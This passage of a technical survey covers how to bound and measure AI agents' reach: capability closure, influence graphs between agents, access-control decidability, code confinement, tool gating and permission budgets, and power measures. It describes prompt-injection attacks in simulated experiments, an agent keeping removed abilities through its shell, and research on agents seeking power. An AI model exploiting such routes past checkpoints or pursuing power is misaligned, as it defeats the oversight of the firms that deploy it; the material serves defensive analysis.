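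TaskBench comes with labels that show which tool depends on which. For ToolBench, a program inferred the dependencies. It counted a case as conjunctive if a capability appeared in a trajectory along with a set of others and no chain of single prerequisites could explain it. However, an agent may call two tools before a third without needing both, so appearing together doesn't establish a dependency. Two people also labelled a tenth of the trajectories by hand. Their agreement on the ToolBench sample was good (0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce), but that doesn't establish how often the program was right. Spera acknowledges that the program may systematically over- or undercount.

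Both benchmarks date from 2023, which is old for this field. Agents now run for much longer and often write their own code instead of calling a special tool for each step. Spera planned to repeat the test on two more benchmarks, but those also date from 2023, and the paper's latest version lists their results as pending. Spera also has a commercial interest. The paper gives an affiliation with the company Minerva CQ and discloses a provisional patent on using hypergraph closure to check the safety of AI systems.

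The paper also compares three planners on the trajectories with conjunctive dependencies. With realistic delays between calls, a planner that follows a fixed workflow used a joint rule before all its prerequisites were present in 38.2% of cases, and a planner based on pairwise links did so in 21.4%. The planner based on hyperedges never did, because by design it uses a rule only when all the rule's prerequisites are present.

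To measure effective authority, the rules must also describe what an agent can cause, not the proper order of work. In Spera's worked example, an agent books a trip to Paris. Starting from the traveller's request and profile, the closure grows to all twelve capabilities in five rounds. One rule makes a flight booking depend on both a price and a visa check. A careful travel agent would check the visa first, but airlines generally sell tickets to people who haven't done so. Someone who took this rule as a limit on what the agent can do would wrongly conclude that an agent without a visa tool can't buy a ticket.

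The 42.6% figure is therefore decent evidence that joint requirements are common in ordinary tool use. It doesn't measure how many of them lead to harm, and Spera doesn't claim that it does.

### Errors in the framework

The closure algorithm and the three-node proof are correct. But the paper's second version, dated 19 March 2026, also contains three false claims, each of which would mislead someone who tried to use the framework.

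**Closure gain is not submodular.** The gain from adding a set B is the number of capabilities by which it enlarges the closure:

gain(B) = |cl(A ∪ B)| − |cl(A)|

Spera states that this function is submodular, meaning that an addition never gains more when you already have more. The three-node example refutes this. Adding u₂ to the empty set gains 1, but adding it when u₁ is already present gains 2, because u₁ and u₂ together bring in f. The same effect makes unions of safe sets unsafe, so the claim conflicts with the paper's main result.

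Without submodularity, picking the best addition one at a time is no longer guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible gain. Suppose we may add two capabilities. Together, u₁ and u₂ would unlock 100 others, but either alone would unlock none. w₁ and w₂ would each unlock one other by itself. If we pick one at a time, we choose w₁ and w₂, for a total gain of 4, while choosing u₁ and u₂ would gain 102. An auditor who looks for the most consequential additions one at a time can therefore miss the dangerous combinations.

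**Recognizing a minimal unsafe set is easy.** A set is minimally unsafe if it is unsafe but becomes safe when we remove any one member. We can test this by running the closure on the whole set, and then once more for each member with that member left out. We don't need to try removing several members at once, because taking more away from a safe set never makes it unsafe. For the mailbox and the web forms, this takes three runs, which show that the two are unsafe together and that each is safe alone, so the pair is minimally unsafe. Spera, however, states that the test is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method is known and that probably none exists. *Capability Safety as Datalog* repeats the claim.

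*Listing* every minimal unsafe set can take extremely long. If a forbidden outcome requires thirty things, and each has its own pair of tools, either of which can supply it, there are more than a billion such sets. Spera suggests computing the full list in advance and comparing every new group of agents with it. Pooling the group's capabilities and running the closure once is simpler and gives the same answer without the list.

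**The audit map is incomplete.** Spera defines a "near-miss frontier" as the capabilities that are safe to add and are the only missing prerequisite of some rule. Spera argues that every safe extension of an agent begins with a member of this frontier, so an audit map based on it covers everything the agent could safely acquire. Rule 4 is a counterexample. The assistant lacks both the payroll password and the director's phone, so neither is the only missing prerequisite and neither is in the frontier. Yet the firm could give it the password in March and the phone in April, after which it could change salary payments. The map also lists a fixed number of capabilities that would enlarge the closure most, but the password, the phone and the ability to change salary payments may not be among them.

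Recomputing the map after each change would partly solve this, since the phone joins the frontier as soon as the assistant has the password. The firm would then get a warning one step ahead, but its February map would not have included salaries.

### Resources that run out and rules nobody wrote down

The closure treats every capability as permanent, so it can include outcomes that can't be reached. Suppose the firm has 3,000 euros, enough for either a server or a month of a programmer's time, and some outcome needs both. The closure includes that outcome because each purchase is possible on its own, although the firm can't afford both. Petri nets, an older kind of model, avoid this error by using up the inputs of each step, but they make it much harder to compute which outcomes can be reached.

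Other people can also take capabilities away. When the assistant resets the shop account, the shop may notify the account's owner, who could block the card before any order goes through. The rules cannot express this, because in Spera's model a new capability never removes an old one. Such errors make an agent look more powerful than it is. This is usually the better kind of error when deciding what to permit, but a firm that relied on the closure alone would reject some harmless configurations.

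Missing rules are more worrying, because they make the closure too small. Rule 2 holds only because somebody once saved a card in the shop account, and the assistant's settings don't show this. Tools can also do things that nobody has listed. *ACaM* (2026) describes "capability laundering", in which an agent has a dangerous capability that no tool's description declares. Its method analyses the tools' code and combines the results with judgments of what the tools mean in practice, in a single graph for the whole agent. This may find hidden functions in a tool, but it won't find the saved card.

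A general-purpose tool such as code execution makes the assumption even less plausible. An agent that can run code can write a program for a purpose nobody anticipated, so no finite list of rules covers what the tool adds. The program can usually use the files, network access and stored passwords of the machine it runs on.

*Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) describes one session in which a coding agent sorted its own tools into ten classes by effect, such as reaching the network. For five of the ten classes, the agent would keep the effect even if an administrator removed the tools named for it, because the shell, which runs arbitrary commands, can do the same thing. Without its file-writing tools, for example, the agent could still write files through the shell. The count is rough because it depends on the agent's own reading of the tools' descriptions, but it agrees with what Chen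 and colleagues found for OpenCode, where blocking the file editor made no difference as long as the shell remained.

The best way to handle such a tool is probably to list what its environment allows programs to do, rather than everything programs might do. If the code runs in a closed environment with no network connection or passwords, and with access to one folder, the rule is simply that code execution allows any change to that folder. If it runs on an employee's laptop, code execution allows nearly everything the employee can do on it, so other tools add little. The closure is then still correct, but most of the work is in describing the environment.

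### Reach through other agents

When a firm runs several agents, one can affect the world through the others. Suppose the firm adds an accounting agent, which reads a shared spreadsheet of expected invoices and pays them. The office assistant has no right to pay invoices, but if it can write to the spreadsheet, it may be able to get one paid, much as Bob could change the account file through Alice.

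In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) maps such connections in an influence graph whose nodes are agents. A link from agent U to agent V requires that U can write to something V can read or that the two can exchange messages. Writing can create a one-way link, so the assistant can influence the accounting agent through the spreadsheet even if the accounting agent cannot influence the assistant. Parisel treats messages as two-way because an agent that delegates a task also reads the answer, which may contain a prompt injection.

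The contact must also matter enough. Parisel arranges the firm's resources in a tree, like an organization chart, and defines the distance between two of them as

d = F · 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth in the tree of the smallest unit that contains both, and F is a weight between 1 and 2 for sensitivity. Two resources that share only the top level are 0.5 apart before weighting. With each level further down, the distance falls to a quarter. The strength of a link created by a shared resource is the largest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read. The firm sets a threshold θ, and the graph includes only links at least that strong.

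An agent's *effective autonomy* is its own permitted actions plus those of every agent it can reach by following links. If there is a link from the assistant to the accounting agent, the assistant's effective autonomy includes paying invoices. If the accounting agent can also write to a file that the payroll agent reads, and that link is strong enough, the assistant's effective autonomy also includes the payroll agent's actions.

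Parisel calls this exposure, and doesn't claim that U can command V. One reason is that the accounting agent may check every invoice against a signed order and ignore the rest, and the graph doesn't show such behaviour. It gives what Drossopoulou and colleagues call a topological bound, which depends on who can contact whom. Another reason is that a path may consist of unrelated contacts. The accounting agent may read invoices in one file and write holiday dates in another, so that nothing the assistant writes reaches payroll. Parisel recommends using the graph to decide which arrangements deserve a review.

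Effective autonomy can also be too small, because the threshold removes some important links between agents whose work is close together. In Parisel's example, one agent submits evidence to request a restricted finance resource, and a second agent reads the evidence and decides whether to release the resource. The link from the requester to the decider has a strength of 0.219, which just meets the threshold. The link back has a strength of only 0.014, so the graph omits it, even though the decision gives the requester access. A separate test catches this case by looking for what Parisel calls decision manipulation, in which an agent can influence whoever controls its access.

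The other gap is that effective autonomy pools the actions of several agents but doesn't work out what those actions make possible in combination, although further tests cover some risky combinations, such as access to two domains that the firm wants to keep apart. We can combine the two frameworks by using Parisel's graph, with the threshold at zero, to find which agents' capabilities to pool, and then running Spera's closure on the pool. The pool will often be very large, since one shared calendar can connect every agent in a firm. Parisel gives only an invented example and leaves it to future work to test how many of the flagged arrangements are real problems.

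An agent may also be able to start new agents. According to *Reachability, Not Observation*, starting a copy with the same tools leaves the closure unchanged because the copy can't do anything the original couldn't, though copies may reach the same outcomes sooner. Starting an agent with tools the original lacks enlarges the closure, and permission to start it counts as a route to all of those tools.

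### People who can grant access

People fit into the same scheme. Suppose some colleague would raise the assistant's order limit to 1,000 euros if a convincing email asked for it. This adds a fifth rule to the list:

5. sending mail → orders up to 1,000 euros

In the first run of the algorithm, sending mail led to nothing. Now it is enough by itself to produce an order above 100 euros, so taking away the mailbox and the web forms would no longer prevent one. Parisel's decision manipulation has the same structure when a person makes the decision. The assistant writes the request and may also write the sales figures or the summary of past spending that the colleague consults before agreeing.

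A closure can only represent a colleague as always agreeing, if the rule is on the list, or never agreeing, if it isn't. For a worst case, we can include every person who has the power to grant something. Giving each rule a probability is more informative, but the result then depends heavily on how the people are connected.

Suppose each colleague independently has a 5% chance of agreeing to a request that should be refused. If any one of twenty colleagues can raise the limit, and the assistant writes to all of them, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If two particular colleagues must both agree, the chance is 0.25%. Conjunctive dependencies can make two safe agents unsafe together, but a firm can also create one on purpose, by requiring two signatures, so that fooling one person is not enough.

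The 0.25% figure assumes that the two colleagues judge independently. If the second sees the first signature and approves 80% of whatever the first has approved, the chance rises to 4%, and the second signature adds little protection. The chance also rises if both rely on the same misleading summary from the assistant.

With these numbers, reducing how many people can grant access works better than asking everyone to be more careful. If training cut each colleague's chance of agreeing from 5% to 1%, an assistant that wrote to all twenty would still succeed 18% of the time. If only one colleague could raise the limit, it would succeed 5% of the time even without the training.

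## When an upper bound on reach can be proved

Someone who has to approve the office assistant wants to know what it can never do. The closure from the previous section is enough to determine this only if the list of rules is complete, and the firm can't be sure that it is. The firm needs an upper bound on reach, a set certain to contain everything the agent can reach, so that it can rule out any outcome outside the set. In the 1970s, computer scientists began studying a narrower form of this problem, whether a program can ever obtain a right that it lacks.

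### No general test

In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman describe a computer system by a table with a row for every user or program (a "subject") and a column for everything a subject might have rights over. The cells contain rights such as "read" or "own". A fixed list of commands changes the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present and then performs a few basic operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a row or column. For example, the command for sharing a file checks that one user owns the file and then enters "read" in another user's cell for that file. Commands contain no loops and do no arithmetic.

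A starting table is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands adds that right to a cell that lacked it. Harrison and colleagues prove that no algorithm can tell, for every system and starting table, whether the table is safe.

The proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol, a head positioned at one cell, and a finite number of states. At each step, a fixed rule uses the current state and the symbol under the head to determine which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it will ever enter its final state.

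In the imitation, each tape cell becomes a subject. Subject s₁ owns s₂, s₂ owns s₃ and so on, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol in a cell is a right that the subject has over itself. The machine's state is one more right of this kind, and belongs to the subject where the head is. Suppose the tape contains W, X, Y and Z, the head is at the second cell, and the machine is in state q. Suppose also that the rule for q and X is to write Y, move left and enter state p. The command for this rule checks that the right entries are present, deletes q and X, and enters Y and p:

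| Subject | Rights over itself before | Rights over itself after |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | W | W, p |
| s₂ | X, q | Y |
| s₃ | Y | Y |
| s₄ | Z, end | Z, end |

The right "end" marks the last cell used so far. When the head moves past it, another command creates a new subject as the next cell, so the tape never runs out. At most one command applies at any time, so the table matches the machine's steps exactly. The right that stands for the final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. A general test for safety would therefore also tell us whether any given Turing machine finishes, and no such test exists.

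Knowing your own system's rules doesn't always help. Some Turing machines can run any program, and if a system's fixed list of commands imitates one of them, no algorithm can work for every starting table.

The theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare it with a result about the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can decide for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, but people can write a grammar for a particular language and prove that the grammar is unambiguous. Miller says the 1976 paper shows that it is "depressingly easy" to design rules that make safety undecidable, and complains that readers often take it to mean that nobody can ever decide safety.

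Anyone who applies the test must also decide whom to trust. An administrator who can grant every right makes any table trivially unsafe, so Harrison and colleagues advise deleting from the table anyone who could grant the right but is trusted not to. For the office assistant, this means leaving out the colleague who could raise its order limit, so the result holds only if that colleague refuses to raise it.

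### Restrictions that make the question decidable

A real computer has limited storage, so it can't keep creating subjects forever. If no command can create anything, the number of possible tables is finite and an algorithm can decide safety. Harrison and colleagues prove that this version of the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that solving it takes only a moderate amount of memory, but every known method can take exponentially long.

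Another restriction is to let each command perform only one basic operation. A command can then create a subject or grant a right, but not both. New subjects start without rights and are interchangeable, so a leak never needs more than one of them. This limits the length of the shortest sequence that leaks a right. For any one system of this kind, testing for a leak takes polynomial time, so the test stays manageable as the table grows. If a single test must work for all such systems, the problem is NP-complete. A known leak is then still easy to confirm, but there is probably no fast way to find one.

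Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found a mistake in this proof, which several textbooks had copied. The proof assumes that deleting a right never helps to cause a leak. But under the original paper's definition, a right leaks when a command enters it into a cell that lacked it just before, so deleting a right and entering it again counts as a leak. Tripunitara and Li give a corrected proof, and the result still holds. It has little practical value, though, because creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations, so the result doesn't cover systems in which users own the files they create.

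The take-grant model allows unlimited creation but fixes the rules for passing on rights. It represents the system as a graph whose arrows stand for rights. If Alice has a "take" right over Bob, she can copy any of Bob's rights for herself, and if she has a "grant" right over Bob, she can give him any of hers. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* contrasts the 1976 theorem with a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented the same year, for which safety can be decided in time proportional to the system's size. Lipton and Snyder (1977) published an algorithm that does this in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*.

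Spiessens and Van Roy, in *A Practical Formal Model for Safety Analysis in Capability-Based Systems*, explain why the test can be so fast. Nothing in the model depends on the absence of a right, so giving up a right never opens a new route. One new subject for each original subject is also enough to spread rights as far as they can go. But the model can't describe a program that uses a right on someone else's behalf without passing it on, as many security programs do.

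Research on planning has produced similar results for outcomes in general. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) studies problems in which a state is a finite list of yes-or-no facts. Each action requires some facts to be true or false and makes some facts true or false. Deciding whether any sequence of actions leads to a goal is PSPACE-complete, even if every action requires at most two facts to be true and changes at most two.

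Bylander's method shows how a problem can need little memory but a great deal of time. It checks whether one state can lead to another within N steps by trying every possible state as a midpoint, then checking each half in the same way. Forty facts allow about a trillion states, so forty rounds of halving are enough. The procedure has to store only about forty states of forty bits each, or 200 bytes, but it may have to try all trillion midpoints in every round.

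Researchers haven't fully settled the complexity of even very simple versions of the problem. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was still unknown in February 2026 whether the problem is NP-complete when each action has one precondition and one effect. These are worst-case results, so the problem for a particular office may still be easy.

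Planning takes polynomial time if actions only require facts to be true and only make facts true. The closure algorithm handles this case, and it also gives an upper bound for harder cases with little computation. To get the bound, we remove from the real actions every requirement that a fact be false and every effect that makes a fact false. Any sequence that worked before still works, so the closure of the simplified actions includes every fact the agent could have made true. It may also include combinations that can't occur, such as both the server and the programmer's time. If the list of actions is complete, the bound can only overestimate the agent's reach.

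### Confining code

The restrictions above all assume a fixed list of commands or actions. An agent that can run arbitrary code can add to that list. For example, it could write a program that answers messages, leave it running on a server, and use it to create more files, accounts and programs. If nothing limits what the agent's code can affect, the general case applies again.

Inspecting each program before it runs doesn't solve this. For any Turing machine, somebody can write a program that imitates the machine and mails out the salary list if the machine finishes. A checker that always knew whether a program would send the list could therefore decide whether any Turing machine finishes, which no program can do. Real computers have finite memory, so the problem is solvable in principle, but they have far too many possible states to try them all.

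The alternative is to assume that the code will do the worst it can and to control its connections with the outside. In 1973, Lampson posed this as the confinement problem, the problem of how a customer can run an untrusted program on private data without the program leaking the data. Miller compares the solution to buying a pocket calculator from a manufacturer you don't trust. You can see that no wires come out of it, even if you doubt its sums.

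The software equivalent of the box is a loader, which starts a new program from some code and a list of connections. Miller's condition, "loader isolation", requires the program to start with only the connections on the list. Systems often violate this through what Miller calls magic names, which are words in the code that the loader links to a source of authority the customer never supplied. Unix has this problem because its system calls give any program access to more than the caller passed to it. In an agent's code tool, a default network connection or a password left in the environment would also give the program authority that wasn't on the list.

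If the loader does isolate the code, nobody has to understand the code to bound its effects. Code confined to one folder can affect the rest of the world only through people and programs that read the folder's files. Those indirect effects can be large if the folder contains the spreadsheet that the accounting agent uses to pay invoices.

Miller's method works only for programs that the customer starts. If a supplier's service is already running, the customer can't see what else it is connected to. A firm that rents its code tool from another company therefore has to trust that the company has confined the tool.

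### Bounds from connections and from behaviour

Confinement doesn't require predicting exactly what a program will do, and the same approach extends to whole systems. What Bob will eventually be able to cause depends on the behaviour of every program between Bob and the thing affected, and Miller considers this eventual authority too hard to calculate. But a larger set that includes every outcome Bob can cause is enough to rule outcomes out, because Bob can't cause anything outside it. If an outcome is in the larger set, the check shows only that Bob might be able to cause it.

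Miller's two main bounds on authority are the ones labelled topological and behavioural in the work of Drossopoulou and colleagues. Because the topological bound ignores behaviour, it has to allow for every program doing anything its connections permit, so it is the larger of the two:

eventual authority ⊆ behavioural bound ⊆ topological bound

Bounds on permissions alone aren't safe for this purpose, because they miss what Bob can do through Alice.

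Spiessens and Van Roy describe another way to get a safe answer from an intractable problem. A checker can run on a fully detailed model for a fixed amount of computing time and report a possible breach if it hasn't finished. They prefer to calculate an exact answer for a simplified model and add detail only where they need precision.

The topological bound is most useful in an object-capability system, in which every reference to an object works like one of Hardy's tokens. In such a system, Miller lists only four ways for Bob to have access to Carol:

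- Bob had it at the start.
- Bob created Carol.
- Whoever created Bob already had access to Carol and gave it to him.
- Someone with access to both passes it on.

Miller writes that "only connectivity begets connectivity". If two groups of objects start with no path between them, no path between them can ever form, whatever the programs in either group do. But on the open web, an agent can contact any site whose address it knows or guesses, so a bound based on connections excludes very little.

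To see the difference between the bounds, suppose the office manager wants to let the assistant pay suppliers and to be able to withdraw this later. The manager uses a pattern that Redell described in 1974, called a caretaker. A small program, the forwarder, sits between the assistant and the payment service. It forwards payments to approved suppliers for as long as the manager leaves it switched on. Leaving the assistant's mail and web access aside for the moment, these are the connections:

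- manager → assistant, forwarder, payment service
- assistant → forwarder
- forwarder → payment service
- payment service → archive of past payments
- payroll clerk → salary database

For the topological bound, we ignore what the programs are for. The assistant can call the forwarder, which could reply with its own reference to the payment service. The payment service could then give the assistant its reference to the archive. The bound therefore includes everything the assistant could do with direct access to the payment service and the archive. It doesn't include the salary database, because nothing in the assistant's group has a reference to the clerk or the database.

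For the behavioural bound, we read the forwarder's code and confirm that it accepts only approved suppliers and returns only a text receipt. We also confirm that the payment service never hands out references to itself or to the archive, and we trust the manager not to hand them out either.

| Outcome | Connections only | Connections and behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant pays an approved supplier | maybe | maybe |
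| The assistant pays somebody else | maybe | no |
| The assistant reads the archive | maybe | no |
| The assistant changes a salary | no | no |

The assistant's permissions consist of a single entry, the right to call the forwarder, which doesn't distinguish between these four outcomes.

When the manager switches the forwarder off, the behavioural bound no longer includes payments to approved suppliers. The topological bound stays the same because all the connections are still there. According to Miller, some researchers concluded that capability systems can't revoke access because they looked only at permissions, and Bob has permission to call the forwarder both before and after it is switched off.

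Updates also affect the two bounds differently. If a new version of the payment service puts a login link in every receipt, the assistant may become able to pay anyone and read the archive, which would make the behavioural bound wrong until somebody notices. The topological bound's "no" for salaries still holds after any update to these programs that doesn't add a new connection from outside.

The forwarder also exposes a weakness in the take-grant model. Spiessens and Van Roy point out that the model has to treat the forwarder as an active program, because it uses its access to the payment service. If the forwarder also has a way to grant rights to the assistant, the model assumes that it will grant all of them. They therefore describe each program by eight yes-or-no properties, such as whether it may hand over access when another program calls it. This gives 256 kinds of behaviour, while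 take-grant has only two, active and passive. They found even 256 too few for many practical patterns, so they also let a program's behaviour depend on which other program it is dealing with.

### Conditions for bounding an agent

These results suggest four conditions under which a firm can prove a useful bound on an AI agent's reach. One is a closed list of tools. The list can be long, but if the agent can install a tool or connect to a new service during a run, an analysis of the original list no longer covers everything the agent can do.

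Every effect must also pass through a checkpoint that the firm controls and that can block a call. The checkpoint would have to cover web forms as well as the ordering tool, because the assistant can also reset the shop account and order on the shop's website. It would also have to identify which form submissions place orders.

If the bound relies on how a tool behaves, that behaviour must stay fixed. A firm can keep using one version of a program on its own machines, but the operator of an online service can change it at any time. It is safer to assume that such a service could do anything its connections allow.

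Finally, caps should apply to totals rather than to single calls. Suppose a checkpoint allows the assistant to spend at most B euros a month, and c is the total so far. It approves a payment of x euros only if

c + x ≤ B

and it adds x to c before sending the payment. The total starts at zero and no approval can raise it above B, so it never exceeds B, whatever the order or number of calls. This short argument needs no search through the agent's strategies and no assumptions about the language model. It also holds for several agents that share the checkpoint, provided that it handles one request at a time. Otherwise, two agents could ask at the same moment and both get approval based on the old total.

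With B at 500 euros, it takes at least ten months to lose 5,000 euros through the checkpoint. The 100-euro limit on single orders sets no such minimum. But a cap on totals works only for harms that add up, such as money spent or records read. It does not prevent a single email from binding the firm to a contract.

### Causal gating and elastic privilege

Two designs from 2026 try to limit an agent's authority while it works, instead of fixing its permissions beforehand. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026), Iyer and Babu propose risk-aware causal gating, which controls the tools an agent can see at each step. The firm describes each tool by the facts it requires, the facts it makes true, and its risk. Software then searches for the best sequence of tools from the present state to the goal, and shows the agent only what could come next. Each sequence has the score

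number of tools + λ × total risk

where a low-risk tool counts 0, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4, and a lower score is better. The firm chooses λ according to how much it wants to avoid risk.

A medium- or high-risk tool also stays hidden until the state contains a fact that authorizes it, such as "recipient confirmed". Only trusted tools, such as one that asks the user, may establish these facts. If no trusted tool can establish a missing fact, the system stops and asks for help. An agent asked to summarize an email therefore never sees the tools for forwarding or deleting it.

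Iyer and Babu tested the design on 182 simulated tasks with a library of 100 tools. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool either looks useful before the agent is authorized to use it or isn't needed at all. They attacked each of these 80 tasks with three differently worded prompt injections. The agent in the main test was a simple program that follows an injected instruction whenever the required tool is visible to it.

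| Tools the agent sees | Tasks completed | Risky tools visible per step | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 26 | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 100% | 2.66 | 100% |
| All that can run in the present state | 100% | 1.51 | 75% |
| Next on the shortest path, without gating | 100% | 0.20 | 25% |
| Gated, λ = 0.5 | 89% | 0.15 | 0% |
| Gated, λ = 2 | 100% | 0.18 | 0% |

At λ = 2, gating did not stop the agent from completing any tasks. At λ = 0.5, it stopped the agent from completing about 20 of the 182, because a short route through a forbidden tool still scored better than the longer permitted route, and the gate then blocked the short route. So a firm that cares less about risk can end up with an agent that completes fewer tasks. Iyer and Babu also ran the 80 harder tasks with seven language models. Gating again reduced successful attacks from 25% to zero, and the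 models completed every task that needed an authorized action. With gating, they used an average of 17% more tokens per task (2,456 instead of 2,101).

The attack success rate of zero follows almost directly from the design, since an agent can't call a tool that the platform withholds. The completion rate is more informative, but it comes from tasks that Iyer and Babu wrote themselves, with a complete description of every tool. The 25% also depends on their choice of tasks, because 20 of the 80 contain a risky shortcut. When they let the injected text forge the authorizing fact, attacks succeeded in 25% of cases even with gating.

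Gating also bounds the visible tools better than it bounds outcomes. Once the assistant is authorized to send mail, the gate does not control what it writes or to whom. Because risk levels apply to individual tools, the gate can miss dangerous combinations of tools that are harmless on their own.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a cap on the total authority an agent holds over time. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more, within limits its owner sets. A program outside the language model issues the extra permissions for a limited time and charges the agent's budget for them by the minute. In the paper's example, permission to read costs 1 unit, to write 3 and to administer 9. The price rises when the agent makes repeated requests and when it gets closer to a forbidden combination of permissions.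 The agent sees the prices and can return permissions it no longer needs. If its budget runs out, it loses all extra permissions at once.

Let e(t) be the total weight of the extra permissions at time t, b the budget at the start, and r the rate at which the budget refills. If the owner approves no additional credit, then over a period of length T,

∫ e(t) dt ≤ b + rT

As with the spending cap, the agent can't use more budget than it started with plus what it received. With a starting budget of 600 units and a refill of 5 a minute, the right-hand side is 900 for one hour. Write permission for one code repository has weight 3, so the agent could have at most 300 minutes of it in total, enough for five repositories for the whole hour. The real maximum is lower because of the price increases.

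However large the budget, one session also may not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to affect the outside world. Each of these counts toward this limit until the session ends, even if the agent has returned the permission, because what it has read may still be in its context.

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated attack. A coding agent summarizes problem reports on a public project, and one report contains an instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent requests access to private repositories one after another and gets it for eight, each for 11 to 18 minutes, before the budget runs out. The ceiling prevents a leak by blocking the agent's requests to publish, both while it has access to the private code and afterwards. Parkinson and colleagues note that the budget limits exposure rather than harm, since a leak can take seconds.

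Nobody knows yet how much elastic privilege would reduce task completion, because the paper is a proposal and includes no experiments. The ceiling seems certain to block some legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project, unless the owner makes an exception. An attacker could also use up the budget to stop the agent from working. Parkinson and colleagues propose testing whether agents respond to the prices at all, and whether they complete fewer tasks as a result.

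Both designs depend on the checkpoint condition. Iyer and Babu assume that the agent can't call a hidden tool by any other route. Parkinson and colleagues assume that everything the agent can do passes through the program that issues permissions, which they call their most demanding assumption. Passwords stored inside tools and confused deputies violate the checkpoint condition.

### Safe bounds and tight bounds

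A firm can always get a safe upper bound by assuming the worst about every component. But for an agent with mail and web access, that bound includes nearly every outcome, even many that will never happen, so the administrator learns almost nothing from it. A tighter bound requires facts about the components, and someone has to recheck those facts after every update.

The firm needs good facts about only some parts of the system. Miller observes that two groups of objects with few connections between them can interact only as the objects that bridge them allow. In the payment example, the firm only needs to examine the forwarder and the payment service and to trust the manager. It doesn't have to examine the archive or the assistant's language model.

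This works less well when the bridge is a person. If we add the assistant's mail, which the payment example left out, the assistant can write to the payroll clerk, and the topological bound for "the assistant changes a salary" goes from "no" to "maybe". To restore the "no", the firm could have the checkpoint block mail to the clerk and to anyone who might forward it. Or it could assume that the clerk never changes a salary because of an email. Tests could disprove that assumption, but they couldn't prove it, however many times the clerk refused, and the firm can't check a person's behavior by reading code.

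## Turning a set of options into a measure of power

An upper bound can show what the office assistant will never do, but not which of two assistants can do more. Suppose the firm must choose between an assistant that can send mail but not place orders and one that can do the reverse. The mail assistant might get a colleague to sign a contract, and the ordering assistant might spend 2,000 euros. Each can reach outcomes that the other can't, so neither reachable set contains the other.

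Two sets of options are easy to compare when one contains the other. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) describes a position by all the probability distributions over final outcomes that an agent could bring about from it. One position is more powerful than another if it offers all the same distributions and at least one more. Tarsney proves that an agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. For example, a destroyed agent has only one distribution left, which a surviving agent could usually also get by doing nothing. But nearly every real choice closes off something, so, as Tarsney admits, this comparison can rarely rank the options that agents face.

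To compare any two sets, we have to give each of them a size.

### Counting the options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank menus, finite sets of options from which a person may choose one. They proposed three axioms:

- All menus with a single option offer equal freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
- A menu with two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of the two.
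- If we add the same new option to two menus, whichever offered more freedom before still does, and if they were equal, they stay equal.

They proved that only one consistent ranking satisfies all three, and it ranks menus by the number of options. For example, the menus {a} and {c} rank equally, so adding b to both means that {a, b} and {b, c} rank equally. The menus {b} and {d} also rank equally, so adding c to both means that {b, c} and {c, d} rank equally. Therefore {a, b} and {c, d} rank equally, and the same steps work for menus of any size. A longer menu always ranks higher because {a, b} ranks above {a}, and adding the same further options to both preserves that order.

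Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive principle". The standard objection is that it counts near-identical options in full. Suppose one assistant can only book a courier and another can only order paper from shop A. The axiom about single options makes them equal. If both can then also order the same paper from shop B, the axiom about additions keeps them equal, even though the first can get the firm a courier or paper and the second can get it only paper.

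One obvious fix, sorting similar options into groups and counting the groups, treats similarity as all or nothing. Two brands of paper count either as the same option or as being as different as paper and a courier. In *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, Van Hees (2004) looked for a way to rank sets of options that accounts for diversity without using anyone's preferences, but tried several measures of the distance between options and reached an impossibility result with each.

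The economist Amartya Sen thought that a measure of freedom had to take preferences into account. Suppose somebody else decides whether you walk home normally or hop home on one leg. Under the axiom about single options, you are equally free in both cases, which Sen found absurd. Jones and Sugden suggested that a new option adds freedom if and only if some reasonable person in your position might prefer it to everything already on the menu. Adding "walk" to a menu with only "hop" then adds freedom, while adding "hop" to a menu with only "walk" does not. Both additions produce the same menu, so "walk" alone must offer more freedom than "hop" alone, which contradicts the axiom.

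Menus also leave out other people, because the holder is assumed to get whatever they pick. *AuthorityLens*, the study of coding agents described earlier, counts outcomes too, but it also records who has to cooperate. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) treats menu rankings and measures of voting power as special cases of measuring an agent's influence over the outcome of a game.

### POWER

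If the value of a set of options depends on what somebody might want, we can average over many possible goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, do this for an agent that moves between a finite number of states. They define

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V\*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

The symbols mean the following:

- s is the agent's present state.
- R is a reward function, which gives every state a number for how good it is under one particular goal.
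- γ is the discount rate, between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now.
- V\*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward that the agent could expect to collect from s under R, if it made the best possible choice at every step.
- E is the average over reward functions drawn from a probability distribution D.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is. The weights on all future steps, γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the fraction in front turns a total into an average per step. POWER is therefore the reward per step that an optimal agent could get, averaged over goals.

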